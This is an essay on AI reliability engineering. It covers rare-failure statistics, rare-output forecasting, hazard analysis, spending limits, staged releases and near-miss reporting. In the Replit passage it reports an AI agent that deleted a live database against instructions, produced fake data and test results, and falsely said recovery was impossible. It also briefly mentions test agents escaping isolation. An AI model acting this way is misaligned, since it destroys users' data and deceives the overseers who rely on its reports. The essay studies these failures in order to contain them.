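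That decision is easier for a company to make when outsiders suffer part of the harm. *Downwind of the Labs* (Mogull, 2026) compares the Hugging Face break-in to an industrial accident that spreads into the surrounding community. Hugging Face had no say in whether OpenAI resumed its tests on 7 July.

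## What testing can show about rare failures

The last premise of the inevitability argument is that testing can't rule out large errors. Testing is good at finding common errors. If a payment screener wrongly declines one payment in 100, a bank that runs 1,000 test payments will almost certainly notice. Large errors are harder to test for because people can tolerate them only if they are extremely rare, and it takes a very large number of tests to show that an error is that rare.

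### The rule of three

Suppose the bank tests a screener on *n* payments and sees no large mistake. The screener may never make one, but a screener with a small failure rate *p* could also pass every test. If the tests are independent, the chance of that is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually ask how high *p* could be before a clean run becomes surprising, meaning that it would happen only 5% of the time:

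(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

After *n* tests without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/*n*, a result called the *rule of three*. For 99% confidence, the bound is 4.6/*n*.

After 10,000 clean tests, the upper limit is therefore three failures in 10,000 uses. A system used a billion times a day could still fail 300,000 times a day, or not at all, and the test results would be consistent with either. To bring the limit down to one failure a day, the developer would need three billion clean tests.

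### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation has the best-known requirement of this kind. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites a limit for civil airliners of one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and every aircraft has many critical systems. The official limit left out software faults, an exemption that Littlewood and Strigini say makes little sense when engineers calculate every other risk.

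By the rule of three, showing that a program meets this limit would take three billion failure-free hours, or about 342,000 years with one copy running. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993), by two NASA researchers, uses a stricter requirement of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. They calculated that testers would wait 1.14 million years on average to see one failure, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once. They thought testers could rarely afford more than ten copies because the equipment was so expensive.

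They also examined several possible shortcuts. One is to fix bugs as they appear, plot how quickly the failure rate falls, and extend the trend. In an experiment they cite, the rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would be reliable enough for an airliner after 23 fixes. But the 23rd bug would cause failures so rarely that testing at ten inputs a second would take about 340,000 years to find it.

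The trend slows because testers find the most troublesome bugs first. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A single user would probably never encounter one of these faults, but if 5,000 customers ran the program all the time, each fault would cause an error about once a year. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so testers need another long run without errors before they can trust the repaired program.

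Running two programs side by side doesn't remove the limit either. Butler and Finelli imagine programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If they failed independently, both would fail together about once in ten billion hours. If they instead failed together once in ten million hours, a century of testing would probably reveal no joint failure, and the engineers could believe the pair is 1,000 times safer than it is.

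Testing a system faster than it runs in use is the shortcut that does work. If a system receives one input a day in use and each test takes a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's requirement would take only 1.3 years to check. This didn't help with flight controls, which handle ten or more inputs a second, but it is more useful for today's AI. A bank with enough computers can run a billion old payments through a screener in a few days. Getting a billion correct answers to compare with the results is much harder, and the bank can't test the screener on next year's payments.

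### What a clean record is worth

Littlewood and Strigini put the problem in terms of what an observer should believe. Suppose the observer starts with no opinion about a program's reliability and then sees it run for *t*₀ hours without failing. They show that

chance of another *t* hours without failure = *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has an even chance of running another 1,000 without one, and about a 0.1% chance of running another million. Anyone who expects it to last a million hours after such a short test must have been nearly as confident of that before the test began.

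A simple design or a mathematical proof could justify such a belief. But a proof applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, and that description may leave something out. Littlewood and Strigini think that combining several kinds of evidence would justify somewhat more confidence than testing alone, but nowhere near enough to claim a failure rate as low as one in a billion hours. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, a later international safety standard, recommends statistical testing, but with the caveat that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

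Testing is much more useful when the required reliability is modest. According to Littlewood and Strigini, guidelines for the UK nuclear industry told designers never to assume that safety software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. By the rule of three, 30,000 tests without a failure would show that a program fails no more often than that. The premise that testing can't rule out large errors is therefore true only for failure rates below some threshold, which depends on how many realistic tests people can run.

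### How far a self-driving car must drive

Car makers face a less strict standard than aircraft makers because human drivers crash fairly often. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), from the research organisation RAND, used 2013 figures to calculate how many miles self-driving cars would need to cover to demonstrate their safety relative to US drivers.

| What the company wants to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
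|---|---|---|---|
| Human rate per 100 million miles | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
| Miles to show a rate no higher than that, if no failure occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Miles to measure such a rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Miles to show a rate 20% lower than that | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The 275 million miles come from the rule of three, which here divides 3 by the death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance, and about 500 years to cover 11 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers can't drive enough test miles before selling their cars to prove that the cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers.

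The required distance depends heavily on how much safer the cars are than human drivers. The company would need 215 billion miles to show a 5% reduction in deaths. If the cars caused 80% fewer deaths, about 580 million miles would give it a better than 80% chance of showing that they were safer.

### What Waymo's mileage settles

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, had driven 220.6 million miles without a human driver by the end of March 2026. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) quotes the company's comparison of its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas over the same period. EVwire, a trade newsletter, gives the reductions as numbers of crashes. Dividing each number by the matching percentage reduction gives roughly how many crashes human drivers would have been expected to have over the same distance.

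| Type of crash | Reduction | Expected with human drivers | Waymo's own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 94% | 48 | 3 |
| Airbag deployed | 82% | 373 | 67 |
| Any injury | 82% | 862 | 155 |

Random error can't explain differences this large. If human drivers would have had 48 crashes with serious injuries or deaths, a count of three implies a reduction of at least about 80%, even allowing for that error. Waymo's previous update, at 170 million miles, reported similar reductions of 92%, 83% and 82%.

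Bias is a more serious concern, because Waymo did the analysis and the human figures are estimates. Kalra and Paddock cite a study suggesting that people fail to report about a quarter of injuries and 60% of crashes. IIHS, a research institute funded by US insurers, found in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* that the comparison takes laborious adjustments because companies and human drivers report crashes under different rules. But the estimate for human drivers would have to be more than five times too high to erase the difference in injury crashes. I think the evidence is strong enough to say that Waymo's cars cause far fewer injuries than human drivers on the streets where they operate. According to IIHS, companies don't have to publish their mileage and only Waymo does, so nobody can do the same calculation for its competitors.

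Deaths are too rare to show yet whether Waymo's cars have a lower death rate than human drivers. Waymo's most severe crash category combines deaths with serious injuries. At RAND's national rate, human drivers would be expected to have about 2.4 deaths in 220.6 million miles. A fleet exactly as dangerous as the average driver would have a 9% chance of no deaths over that distance, so even a record of zero would not settle the question. The rate on city streets may also differ from the national one. Because Waymo's cars have far fewer serious crashes, it is reasonable to expect fewer deaths, but the death count can't yet confirm that inference.

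The mileage is even weaker evidence about a fault that affects the whole fleet. Suppose a bad software update could make hundreds of cars ignore red lights on the same evening. Applying the rule of three to mileage treats each mile as a separate test, but here each update is one test. After 50 updates without such an event, the upper limit on its chance is about 6% per update, however many miles the cars have driven.

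### Estimating outputs too rare to see

Unlike car makers, developers of language models can give a model the same query thousands of times, and they can often calculate how likely a particular output was even if it never appeared. Two methods use this to estimate how often a model gives an *undesired output*, meaning one its developer has tried to prevent.

A standard test takes one output per query and counts the failures. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) instead estimates the probability *p* that each query produces an undesired output, then studies the queries with the highest *p*. The highest *p* is likely to rise as people send more queries. The researchers, most of whom work at Anthropic, tested the company's models and found that this rise is fairly regular.

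They give every query a score of −ln(−ln *p*), which rises as *p* rises. If *Q*(*n*) is the score that only one query in *n* exceeds, then for large *n*

*Q*(*n*) = *c* + *d* × ln *n*

This is a straight line when one plots the scores against ln *n*. The researchers fit *c* and *d* to the ten highest scores in a small test and extend the line to larger numbers of queries. They base the method on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample.

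Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing an undesired output, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 1 in 1,000 chance. These chances are 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³, so a tenfold increase in queries shrank the exponent by a quarter, from −4 to −3. If the scores follow a straight line, every further tenfold increase does the same. The exponent becomes −2.25 for 10,000 queries and about −1.69 for 100,000, which means chances of about 1 in 180 and 1 in 50. A developer could therefore predict a problem from a test of 1,000 queries that produced no undesired output.

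When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true figure 86% of the time. Across all the test sizes they tried, the share was 72%. Their forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries instead of only the riskiest. This improvement matters because low forecasts give developers false confidence, which makes them more dangerous than high ones. But a factor of ten is still a wide margin, since the true risk could be 1 in 100 when the forecast is 1 in 1,000.

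Most of these results concern the probability of one exact wording, which takes little computation to calculate. An undesired output can be worded in many ways, and estimating their total probability requires repeated sampling. In a smaller experiment that used repeated sampling, the method correctly predicted in three cases out of four whether the worst query's risk would exceed 50%.

Jones and colleagues extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000, but going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones means extrapolating by a factor of a million. They expect the line to continue that far because it has to extend only a little further on a logarithmic chart. But Butler and Finelli wrote in 1993 that a model's accuracy for moderately rare failures is little reason to trust it for extremely rare ones. Checking the forecast would require running the enormous test it was meant to replace.

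### Reweighted sampling

Measuring the risk of a single query can also take thousands of repeats, because an undesired output may not appear sooner. Angell and colleagues repeated each query 10,000 times, which changed how two of their models compared. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each produced undesired outputs on 1.6% of queries when giving only their most likely answer, but after the repeats the shares were 74.0% for Llama and 63.9% for Qwen. A developer comparing the two models on one answer per query would have missed this difference.

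To avoid so much repetition, they used *importance sampling*, a long-established method for rare events. Testers take samples from an altered version of the model in which undesired outputs are more common, then correct for the alteration. They give each undesired output a weight:

weight = its probability in the real model / its probability in the altered version

Adding up these weights and dividing by the total number of samples, including the harmless ones, gives an estimate of the risk in the real model.

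Suppose an undesired output has a 1 in 10,000 chance in the real model and a 1 in 10 chance in the altered one. A tester who takes 500 samples from the real model has a 95% chance of never seeing the output. The same number of samples from the altered model would contain about 50 undesired outputs, each with a weight of 0.0001/0.1, or 0.001. Their weights add up to 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives the correct answer of 1 in 10,000.

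In the researchers' tests, the method matched the results of ordinary sampling with a tenth to a twentieth as many samples. They could check it only on failures common enough for ordinary sampling to find. For example, they estimate that rewording one query raised its risk from five in a trillion to 1.5 in a thousand, and ten thousand repeats could roughly confirm the second figure but not the first. The method will also tend to underestimate the risk if the real model can fail in a way that the altered version rarely does. Because it requires access to the model's internal workings, outside testers usually can't apply it to a commercial product.

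### When future queries differ

Both methods assume that future queries will resemble the tested ones. Jones and colleagues draw their test queries and their simulated future queries from the same source, and say they haven't studied what happens when the two differ. They suggest building tests from past use, which could work well for a company whose customers ask similar questions every month. It would work less well against people who study a model's refusals and change their wording in response, much as card thieves adapt to a fraud screener.

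Angell and colleagues tested whether they could predict the worst risk among queries they hadn't yet measured. They took 309 queries, produced 25 rewordings of each, and randomly put 30% of the results in one group and 70% in another. Estimates from the smaller group predicted the larger one well. But because the split was random, nearly every query in the larger group would have had other versions of itself in the smaller one. The result therefore shows that the method works in the easiest case, when the future closely resembles the past.

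The methods also count all undesired outputs equally. A developer could use them to forecast 40 undesired outputs a month, but someone would still have to find out whether any of those would do serious harm. Angell and colleagues studied single answers from models that don't reason at length before replying. An agent can also cause damage through a series of actions that each look acceptable, and nobody has yet shown that these forecasts work for that kind of failure.

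### Reliability learned from long service

If tests can't demonstrate a failure rate as low as one in a billion hours, airlines must have some other reason to trust their aircraft. The sociologist John Downer argues that they rely on long service with stable designs. Manufacturers change little from one model to the next, so decades of flying older models provide evidence about newer ones.

A thousand aircraft of one unchanged design, each flying 3,300 hours a year, would need about 900 years to complete three billion hours. No single design has a record long enough to prove that it meets the requirement, so part of the evidence has to come from its predecessors. Littlewood and Strigini describe this practice as a series of small improvements, each left in service long enough to build a convincing record. They say it works only if engineers understand how the changed part affects everything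 else. The 737 MAX's predecessors had a long safety record, but that record was no evidence about the new software that made the MAX crash.

A good record also does not guarantee that a system will remain reliable. Littlewood and Strigini mention the Bell telephone switches in the United States, which reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990.

Many AI models are replaced after only a few months, but far more people use them than fly in any aircraft. If a model answers a billion queries a day for 90 days without a large mistake, the rule of three puts its rate of large mistakes below one in 30 billion. That is far lower than any test before release could show, but at a billion queries a day it still allows about one large mistake a month. Doubling the number of queries per day would halve the limit per query but leave the monthly limit unchanged,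 so only a longer period without a large mistake can lower the monthly limit.

By then the developer has replaced the model, and the old model's record is useful only if it carries over to the new one. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if *n* products made by the same method have all succeeded, and the observer started with no opinion, the chance that the next one succeeds is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After eight models in a row without a large mistake, the ninth would still have a 10% chance of making one. They consider even this optimistic, because it assumes that the new product is as similar to the old ones as they were to each other.

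A new language model probably meets that condition less well than a new aircraft. An engineer who redesigns a wing can usually say which other parts the change affects, but retraining can change a model's answers on any subject. People also give a more capable model harder and riskier work, so it faces tasks that its predecessor has no record on.

Some evidence about an older model carries over to its successor, because the two often share training methods and much of their data. A developer can also run millions of old queries through the new model to look for answers that got worse. A *staged release*, which starts with a few users, can catch common faults before they reach everyone. These measures are good at finding failures that occur once in a million queries, but they can't replace years of service as evidence about a failure that might occur once a decade.

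Developers could build longer records by keeping some versions unchanged. If a bank used the same screener for five years without a large mistake, and its payments stayed much the same, it could be 95% confident that the screener makes fewer than one such mistake every 20 months on average. If it replaced the screener every three months, it could be equally confident only that each version makes fewer than one a month. But the older screener would be less accurate than its replacements, and thieves would have five years to learn its weaknesses.

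## How reliability engineering limits damage

Because testing can't rule out a large mistake, engineers try to make errors smaller, quicker to detect and easier to undo, as well as rarer.

Suppose an online shop uses an AI agent to handle 1,000 refund requests a day, and one morning an update makes it pay $40 too much on every request. If nobody notices for 30 days, the shop loses $1.2 million. If somebody notices within an hour, it loses less than $2,000.

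### Looking for failures in advance

*Failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA) starts from the parts of a system. The shop's team lists the steps of the agent's work and asks how each could go wrong. They score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, then multiply the three scores to get a *risk priority number*.

| Failure | Severity | Likelihood | Difficulty of detection | Risk priority number |
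|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes the wrong customer's address | 6 | 4 | 8 | 192 |
| Refunds the wrong amount | 4 | 7 | 4 | 112 |
| Deletes the customer database | 10 | 2 | 1 | 20 |

FMEA is good at finding failures that nobody would think of as disasters, like the wrong address, which could send parcels to strangers for months. But it ranks the loss of the whole database last, because that would be rare and obvious. A single total, like a single accuracy figure, can hide the worst outcome, so the team should deal with the most severe failures first, whatever their total.

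A *fault tree* works backwards from one disaster to the combinations of events that could cause it. Where any one of several causes is enough, the team adds their frequencies. Where several safeguards must all fail, the team multiplies by the chance that each does. With invented numbers, a tree for permanently losing the customer database might look like this:

| Event | What it takes | Times per year |
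|---|---|---|
| The agent tries to delete the live records | It misreads a request (0.2 times a year) or mistakes the live database for a test copy (0.1) | 0.3 |
| The deletion goes through | The permission check also fails (1 in 100) | 0.003 |
| The shop loses the records for good | The backup also fails (1 in 50) | 0.00006 |

If the safeguards fail independently, the shop would lose its records about once in 17,000 years. Suppose instead that the agent's account can also delete the backups, and that half of the deletions that go through wipe out both the records and the backups. The loss would then happen about once in 650 years, or 25 times as often. An FMEA that considers one failure at a time could easily miss this dependence. The absolute figures depend on guesses, but the comparison is useful. Putting the backups under a separate account would reduce the risk as much as making the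 agent 25 times less likely to attempt a deletion.

Leveson's *system-theoretic process analysis* (STPA) can find possible accidents in which every part works as designed. Analysts list the losses they want to avoid, then draw a diagram of who or what controls each process, which commands each controller sends and what feedback it gets. For each command, the analysts ask what would happen if it were missing, wrong, too early or too late.

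Suppose the bank takes a day to confirm each refund. A customer who hasn't received his money asks again that evening. The agent finds no confirmed refund on his order and pays a second time, even though the agent, the payment software and the bank all worked as designed. The shop can prevent this by marking an order as refunded as soon as the agent sends the payment.

In *Beyond the ML Model*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) tried FMEA and STPA on a text-to-image product. Each method revealed 22 possible problems in the stage where developers prepare the training data. Both showed that a filter for removing non-English text might also remove new English words. Only STPA showed that the team setting the filtering rules might deliver them too late for the product team to use. Each analysis took the lead author 10 to 12 hours per stage, a small effort compared with the damage from most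 of the failures it might prevent.

The same people did both analyses, so ideas from one may have influenced the other. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) also reports that STPA has found hazards in conventional systems that less structured methods missed. But finding more hazards doesn't guarantee fewer accidents. Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic (2022), in *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering*, cite safety researchers who question how useful some of these methods are in practice, because most professionals seem to use them to satisfy regulators.

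### Restricting what the agent can do

In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) recommend specifying an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's and limiting its authority as they would an untrusted account's. They want separate software to enforce the limits because an agent may not follow instructions.

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin was building software with Replit's AI agent and had declared a code freeze, meaning that nothing should change. According to the AI Incident Database, the agent reportedly deleted a live database despite repeated instructions not to make changes, and also produced fake data and test results. It then told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the database, but he wrote in a post that LatestLY reproduces that he found he could.

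The freeze was only an instruction, and the agent could still delete live data. Fortune (2025) reports that Replit responded by automatically separating development databases from live ones, improving its rollback system, and adding a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. The separation is the most important change because it doesn't depend on the agent following instructions.

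The deletion could be reversed, which limited the damage, but Lemkin might easily have given up on his data because he had asked the agent whether recovery was possible. Recovery instructions should come from somewhere other than the system that failed. Rolling back can also destroy good work. According to Replit's description, quoted by The Stack, a rollback affects the whole development environment, including the user's edits.

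The refund agent needs some power to do its job, so the shop has to limit the harm it can do with that power. Suppose the payment software rejects any refund above $200 and stops paying once the day's refunds reach $60,000. With the overpayment fault, the agent would reach the daily limit about two-thirds of the way through the first day, after overpaying by about $27,000. If staff always stop a fault within two days, no refund fault can cost more than $120,000.

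That maximum holds however often the agent makes mistakes. The shop therefore only needs to prove that a few lines of ordinary code enforce the limit, which is much easier to test than whether the agent's failure rate is one in a billion.

The limit could delay honest refunds, though, because they might exceed $60,000 on the first working day after Christmas. Some harm also can't be undone. The shop can keep deleted records for a month and hold unusual refunds for a day, but it can't recall an email that reveals a customer's private details.

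Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, address this kind of leak. In their example, an agent moves a work meeting because it clashes with a medical appointment, then emails the user's colleagues and reveals what the appointment is for. They use STPA to find such hazards and turn them into four kinds of rule, which software outside the agent enforces. For the refund agent, the rules might be:

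- Block any command that deletes live customer records.
- Require an entry in the order history after every refund.
- Allow refunds of up to $50 to the original card without asking anyone.
- Ask a person to confirm anything larger or unclear.

Doshi and colleagues tested their approach in a formal model of the calendar agent, using software to search every sequence of actions up to a set length. The software quickly found leaks when there were no rules. With the rules in force, it found none, and the agent could still reschedule events. This is a stronger result than passing a series of tests, but it applies to a model, not a working agent. The rules also depend on correct labels. If a customer's medical note is labeled "public", a rule that blocks private information will let it through.

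### Releasing changes gradually

In a staged release, the shop might give a new version of its agent 1% of refund requests, or ten a day, and increase the share in steps. If wrong refunds rise above a set level, the software automatically goes back to the old version.

This works well for common faults. The overpayment fault would cost about $400 on the first day and would probably show up before the second day. A fault that affects one refund in 100 is harder to catch. The shop would need about 300 requests for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, which takes 30 days at ten requests a day. A fault that affects one refund in 100,000 would take about 300 days to find even if the new version handled every request.

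Going back to the old version also doesn't recover money the new one has paid out or repair records it has changed. The shop has to roll out changes to data and settings in stages, as well as changes to the model. Cloudflare's outage began with a data file that reached its whole network within minutes.

### Checking the agent's decisions

The shop could have a second language model check every refund, but that model might make the same mistakes as the first. A short program that compares the refund with the price the customer paid is a better backup because it works differently. It would catch the $40 overpayment on any full refund. But it uses the same order record as the agent, so it can't detect errors in that record. It also can't determine whether a vase arrived broken.

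The agent can also abstain when it isn't sure and pass the request to staff. Suppose it states its confidence in each of 10,000 decisions, or ten days' work:

| When the agent decides by itself | Share it decides | Its wrong decisions | Its error rate | Requests for staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 100% | 760 | 7.6% | 0 |
| When at least 80% sure | 85% | 310 | 3.6% | 1,500 |
| When at least 95% sure | 60% | 60 | 1.0% | 4,000 |

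If staff get 5% of their requests wrong, the strictest rule cuts total mistakes from 760 to 260. But it also leaves staff with 400 requests a day. At three minutes each, that is 20 hours of work, or about three full-time jobs.

Abstaining helps only if the agent is less confident about the requests it will get wrong. Rabanser and colleagues found that recent models have generally become better at making this distinction in airline customer service, but not on their other test. Even in the table's best case, the agent is confident and wrong 60 times, and the largest mistake could be among those 60.

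The shop should therefore ask for more confidence when more money is at stake. If a review costs *c*, a wrong refund loses the full amount *L*, and reviewers are always right, the agent should decide by itself only when its chance of being right is above

1 − *c*/*L*

If a review costs $2.50, the threshold is 95% for a $50 refund and 99.95% for a $5,000 one. The shop would need about 6,000 correct decisions in a row to show that the agent meets the 99.95% threshold. Sending every $5,000 refund to a person is simpler.

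Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may still be a useful assistant if a person approves its work, but unacceptable if nobody does.

Human review also has limits. Reviewers are prone to automation bias, and Doshi and colleagues note that people who get too many confirmation requests get used to them and stop paying attention. The shop could test its reviewers by secretly adding some wrong refunds to the queue and counting how many they catch.

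Reliability engineering could also reduce the number of cases sent to people. Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, used severity categories adapted from failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to sort the problems that automatic monitors found in an AI auditing system. Across 220 trial runs on artificial documents, fixed rules sent 243 findings to people and 10,210 to automatic tracking. That made the workload manageable, but the monitors didn't distinguish documents with planted errors from clean ones, so a reviewer could have worked through all 243 findings without learning which documents contained those errors.

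Boston and colleagues say that faults in how the auditing system's parts fitted together obscured the planted errors, and they recommend fixing those faults first. This is sensible for a new system, but the study doesn't show that sorting by severity catches serious mistakes. Four of its five authors work for Reins AI, an AI company.

### Making the case that a system is safe enough

A *safety case* sets out the argument for using a system, with evidence for each step, so that other people can challenge it. The shop might claim that a single fault in its agent's refunds will cost at most $120,000, and support the claim like this:

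| Step in the argument | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The payment software rejects refunds above $200 and stops at $60,000 a day | Testers attempted 10,000 forbidden payments, some of them designed to get around the limits, and none went through |
| Staff stop any fault within two days | The shop secretly planted 60 faults during the year, and staff stopped all of them in time |
| The agent has no other way to pay out money | An engineer checks everything the agent's account can do once a week |

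Writing the argument down makes its weak points easier to find. By the rule of three, staff who caught all 60 planted faults might miss up to 5% of similar ones, and real faults may be harder to spot than planted ones. The shop should therefore say that the loss will "very probably" stay below $120,000. The weekly check is an even weaker point, because an engineer could give the agent a new tool on Monday and nobody would check the agent's account until Friday.

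Pan and colleagues propose a similar document, a "reliability case", whose evidence expires when the model, its data or its tools change. An expiry rule could have mattered in OpenAI's cyber tests, where supposedly isolated agents took over a shared service. Under such a rule, discovering this would have invalidated the evidence of isolation. Before the tests resumed, somebody would have had to show that closing the known gaps was enough.

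Requiring a safety case might have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, but only if the reviewer had been willing to reject it. The people who write a safety case usually want the project to go ahead, and they choose which evidence to include. An independent reviewer with the power to stop the project is therefore at least as important as the safety case itself.

### Giving people the power to stop the system

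Somebody in the shop also has to be ready to act on a warning. Dietterich notes that high-reliability organisations let anyone raise an alarm and halt operations. Under that rule, a clerk who saw three strange refunds in a row could turn the agent off without asking a manager. High-reliability organisations also treat a long period without failures as a sign that they aren't looking hard enough.

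Dietterich applies these habits to the software as well. An AI system should monitor its own behaviour for anomalies and near misses, and combine several different models so that one model's error does less harm. It should also track what it and each member of staff are good at, so that it can send a problem to the right person. For example, it might send a disputed charge to someone in accounts and a suspected fraud to an investigator.

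Dietterich cites the writer Paul Scharre's account of the US Navy, which adopted high-reliability practices on its Aegis cruisers after one of them, the Vincennes, shot down an Iranian airliner, killing everyone on board. The example shows that an organisation can change its habits after a disaster, but not how much safer the change made it. Dietterich didn't test his lessons on AI systems either. His rule against using AI for dangerous work outside a high-reliability organisation is still useful, because a manager can apply it before anything goes wrong. A shop with one overworked clerk could follow it by letting an AI agent draft refunds but not pay them.

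### Whether these methods suit systems that keep changing

Engineers developed most of these methods for machines with fixed designs, but an AI developer may change a model every few weeks. Nobody can list a language model's parts and say what each one does. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* adds that language-model agents fail less predictably than rule-based software, and that their errors can compound as they act.

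Martelaro and colleagues heard similar complaints when they interviewed eight people who work on or teach complex systems. One had tried to introduce a new hazard analysis method at a company, which liked the thinking behind it but found it too complicated for the team's schedule. Another said that as soon as a team finishes reviewing its work, it has to start again. Eight interviews can't show how common these problems are, but the reasons are plausible.

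One reply is that much of the analysis concerns what surrounds the model. Rismani and colleagues found their hazards without knowing the image model in detail, and the shop can keep its $200 limit when it replaces its agent. But a more capable agent may find a way around an old limit. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), which applies STPA to advanced AI, therefore requires safeguards to match a model's actual capabilities at all times. Under that requirement, the shop would have to retest its limit with each new model.

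Engineers can also treat each change as a repair and measure whether failures become less frequent. Pan and colleagues did this for self-driving test cars in California, using 479 occasions between December 2017 and November 2019 when a car left self-driving mode. Per mile driven, these became rarer for Cruise and Pony AI but not for Zoox. Waymo's rate seemed to fall slightly, but this could have been chance once they allowed for the events being more irregular than a simple model assumes. The method therefore works on a product that keeps changing, if someone records how much people use it. However, it measures common events such as leaving self-driving mode, which is not the same as crashing.

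Language models may make the analysis faster. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes a tool in which a model produces a long list of possible hazards and an engineer judges them. But *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025) warns that models give inconsistent scores for severity, likelihood and detection, so people have to check them. Adapting a method to learned systems can make it slower. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) presents a version of STPA that covers a model's development as well as its use, and reports that this version finds more hazards but takes longer.

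The objection applies strongly to any failure rate or risk score that a company carries over from an old model to a new one. It applies much less to spending limits, separate backups and an off switch, because a company can test these without understanding how the model works.

### What companies say they do

It is hard to tell how many companies use these safeguards. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, searched public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies for mentions of 24 AI risks. Of the 100 largest companies, 32 acknowledged none of the risks. The researchers estimate that 62% (±8 points) of the largest 1,000 acknowledged none.

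The most relevant risk here is that an AI system may not work reliably in varying conditions. Eighteen of the 100 largest companies acknowledged this risk, as did an estimated 3.6% of the largest 1,000. Only six of the top 100 mentioned the risk that people rely on AI too much or use it unsafely.

Seventy-one of the top 100 companies reported doing something to reduce AI risks, but rarely in enough detail for the researchers to tell which risk a measure was for. Only 68 acknowledged any of the 24 risks, so at least three reported a measure without acknowledging any of them.

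These figures cover what companies publish, which may differ a good deal from what they do. A bank might set strict limits on its AI agents without disclosing them, while another might publish principles that nobody follows. The figures also omit several leading AI developers because their shares don't trade publicly.

The interviews by Martelaro and colleagues suggest some reasons why hazards go unreported. Companies outside regulated industries often have little incentive to analyse hazards, and some have avoided looking for them because a written record could make the company look culpable later. One interviewee had worked for a company that encouraged employees to report possible failures and paid them a bonus if the failure later happened, so an employee whose warning prevented the failure would apparently have received nothing.

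## How failure reporting works and what it misses

A fault too rare for tests to find may still turn up in use, but each user may see it too seldom to recognise a pattern. Suppose 1,000 shops use the same refund agent for 1,000 requests a day each, and one request in a million makes it pay the wrong customer. Each shop will see this about once every 1,000 days and will probably blame a typing mistake, although it happens about once a day across all the shops. If only one shop in ten reports the error to a shared office, that office will get about three nearly identical reports a month, enough to justify looking for a cause.

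### How pilots report near misses

The United States set up such an office for aviation after a crash that a shared report might have prevented. In October 1974, a United Airlines crew had a close call. The pilots told their company but had no way to warn other airlines, according to a NASA presentation (2021). That December, TWA Flight 514 got into similar trouble and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board.

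The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, started a voluntary reporting programme the next year. But the FAA can also fine pilots and suspend their licences. It recognised that this would discourage people from trusting the programme, as AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* explains, so it asked the space agency NASA to receive the reports instead. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes how it handles a report:

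1. A pilot, air traffic controller, flight attendant, mechanic or anyone else involved describes what happened, online or on paper. A strip at the top of the form identifies the reporter.
2. Two analysts read the report within five working days. If it describes a hazard that someone should fix, they can send an alert, without names, to the organisation responsible.
3. The analysts group reports of the same event and choose some for closer study. They may phone the reporter with questions.
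4. NASA returns the strip to the reporter as proof of filing and deletes its own record of the reporter's identity.
5. The reports chosen for study go into a public database without identifying details, and NASA destroys the originals.

The analysts are pilots and retired controllers and mechanics. To avoid conflicts of interest, NASA doesn't let them hold ongoing jobs with the FAA or an airline.

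Reporters get two kinds of protection, which FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out. The FAA won't use a report to punish anyone, unless the report concerns a crime or an accident. The FAA may still learn of a violation in some other way, for example from a controller who saw an aircraft enter restricted airspace. It can then find that the pilot broke the rules, but it will not impose a fine or a suspension if the pilot meets four conditions:

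- The violation was inadvertent.
- It didn't involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA hasn't found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.
- The pilot sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when he became aware of it or should have.

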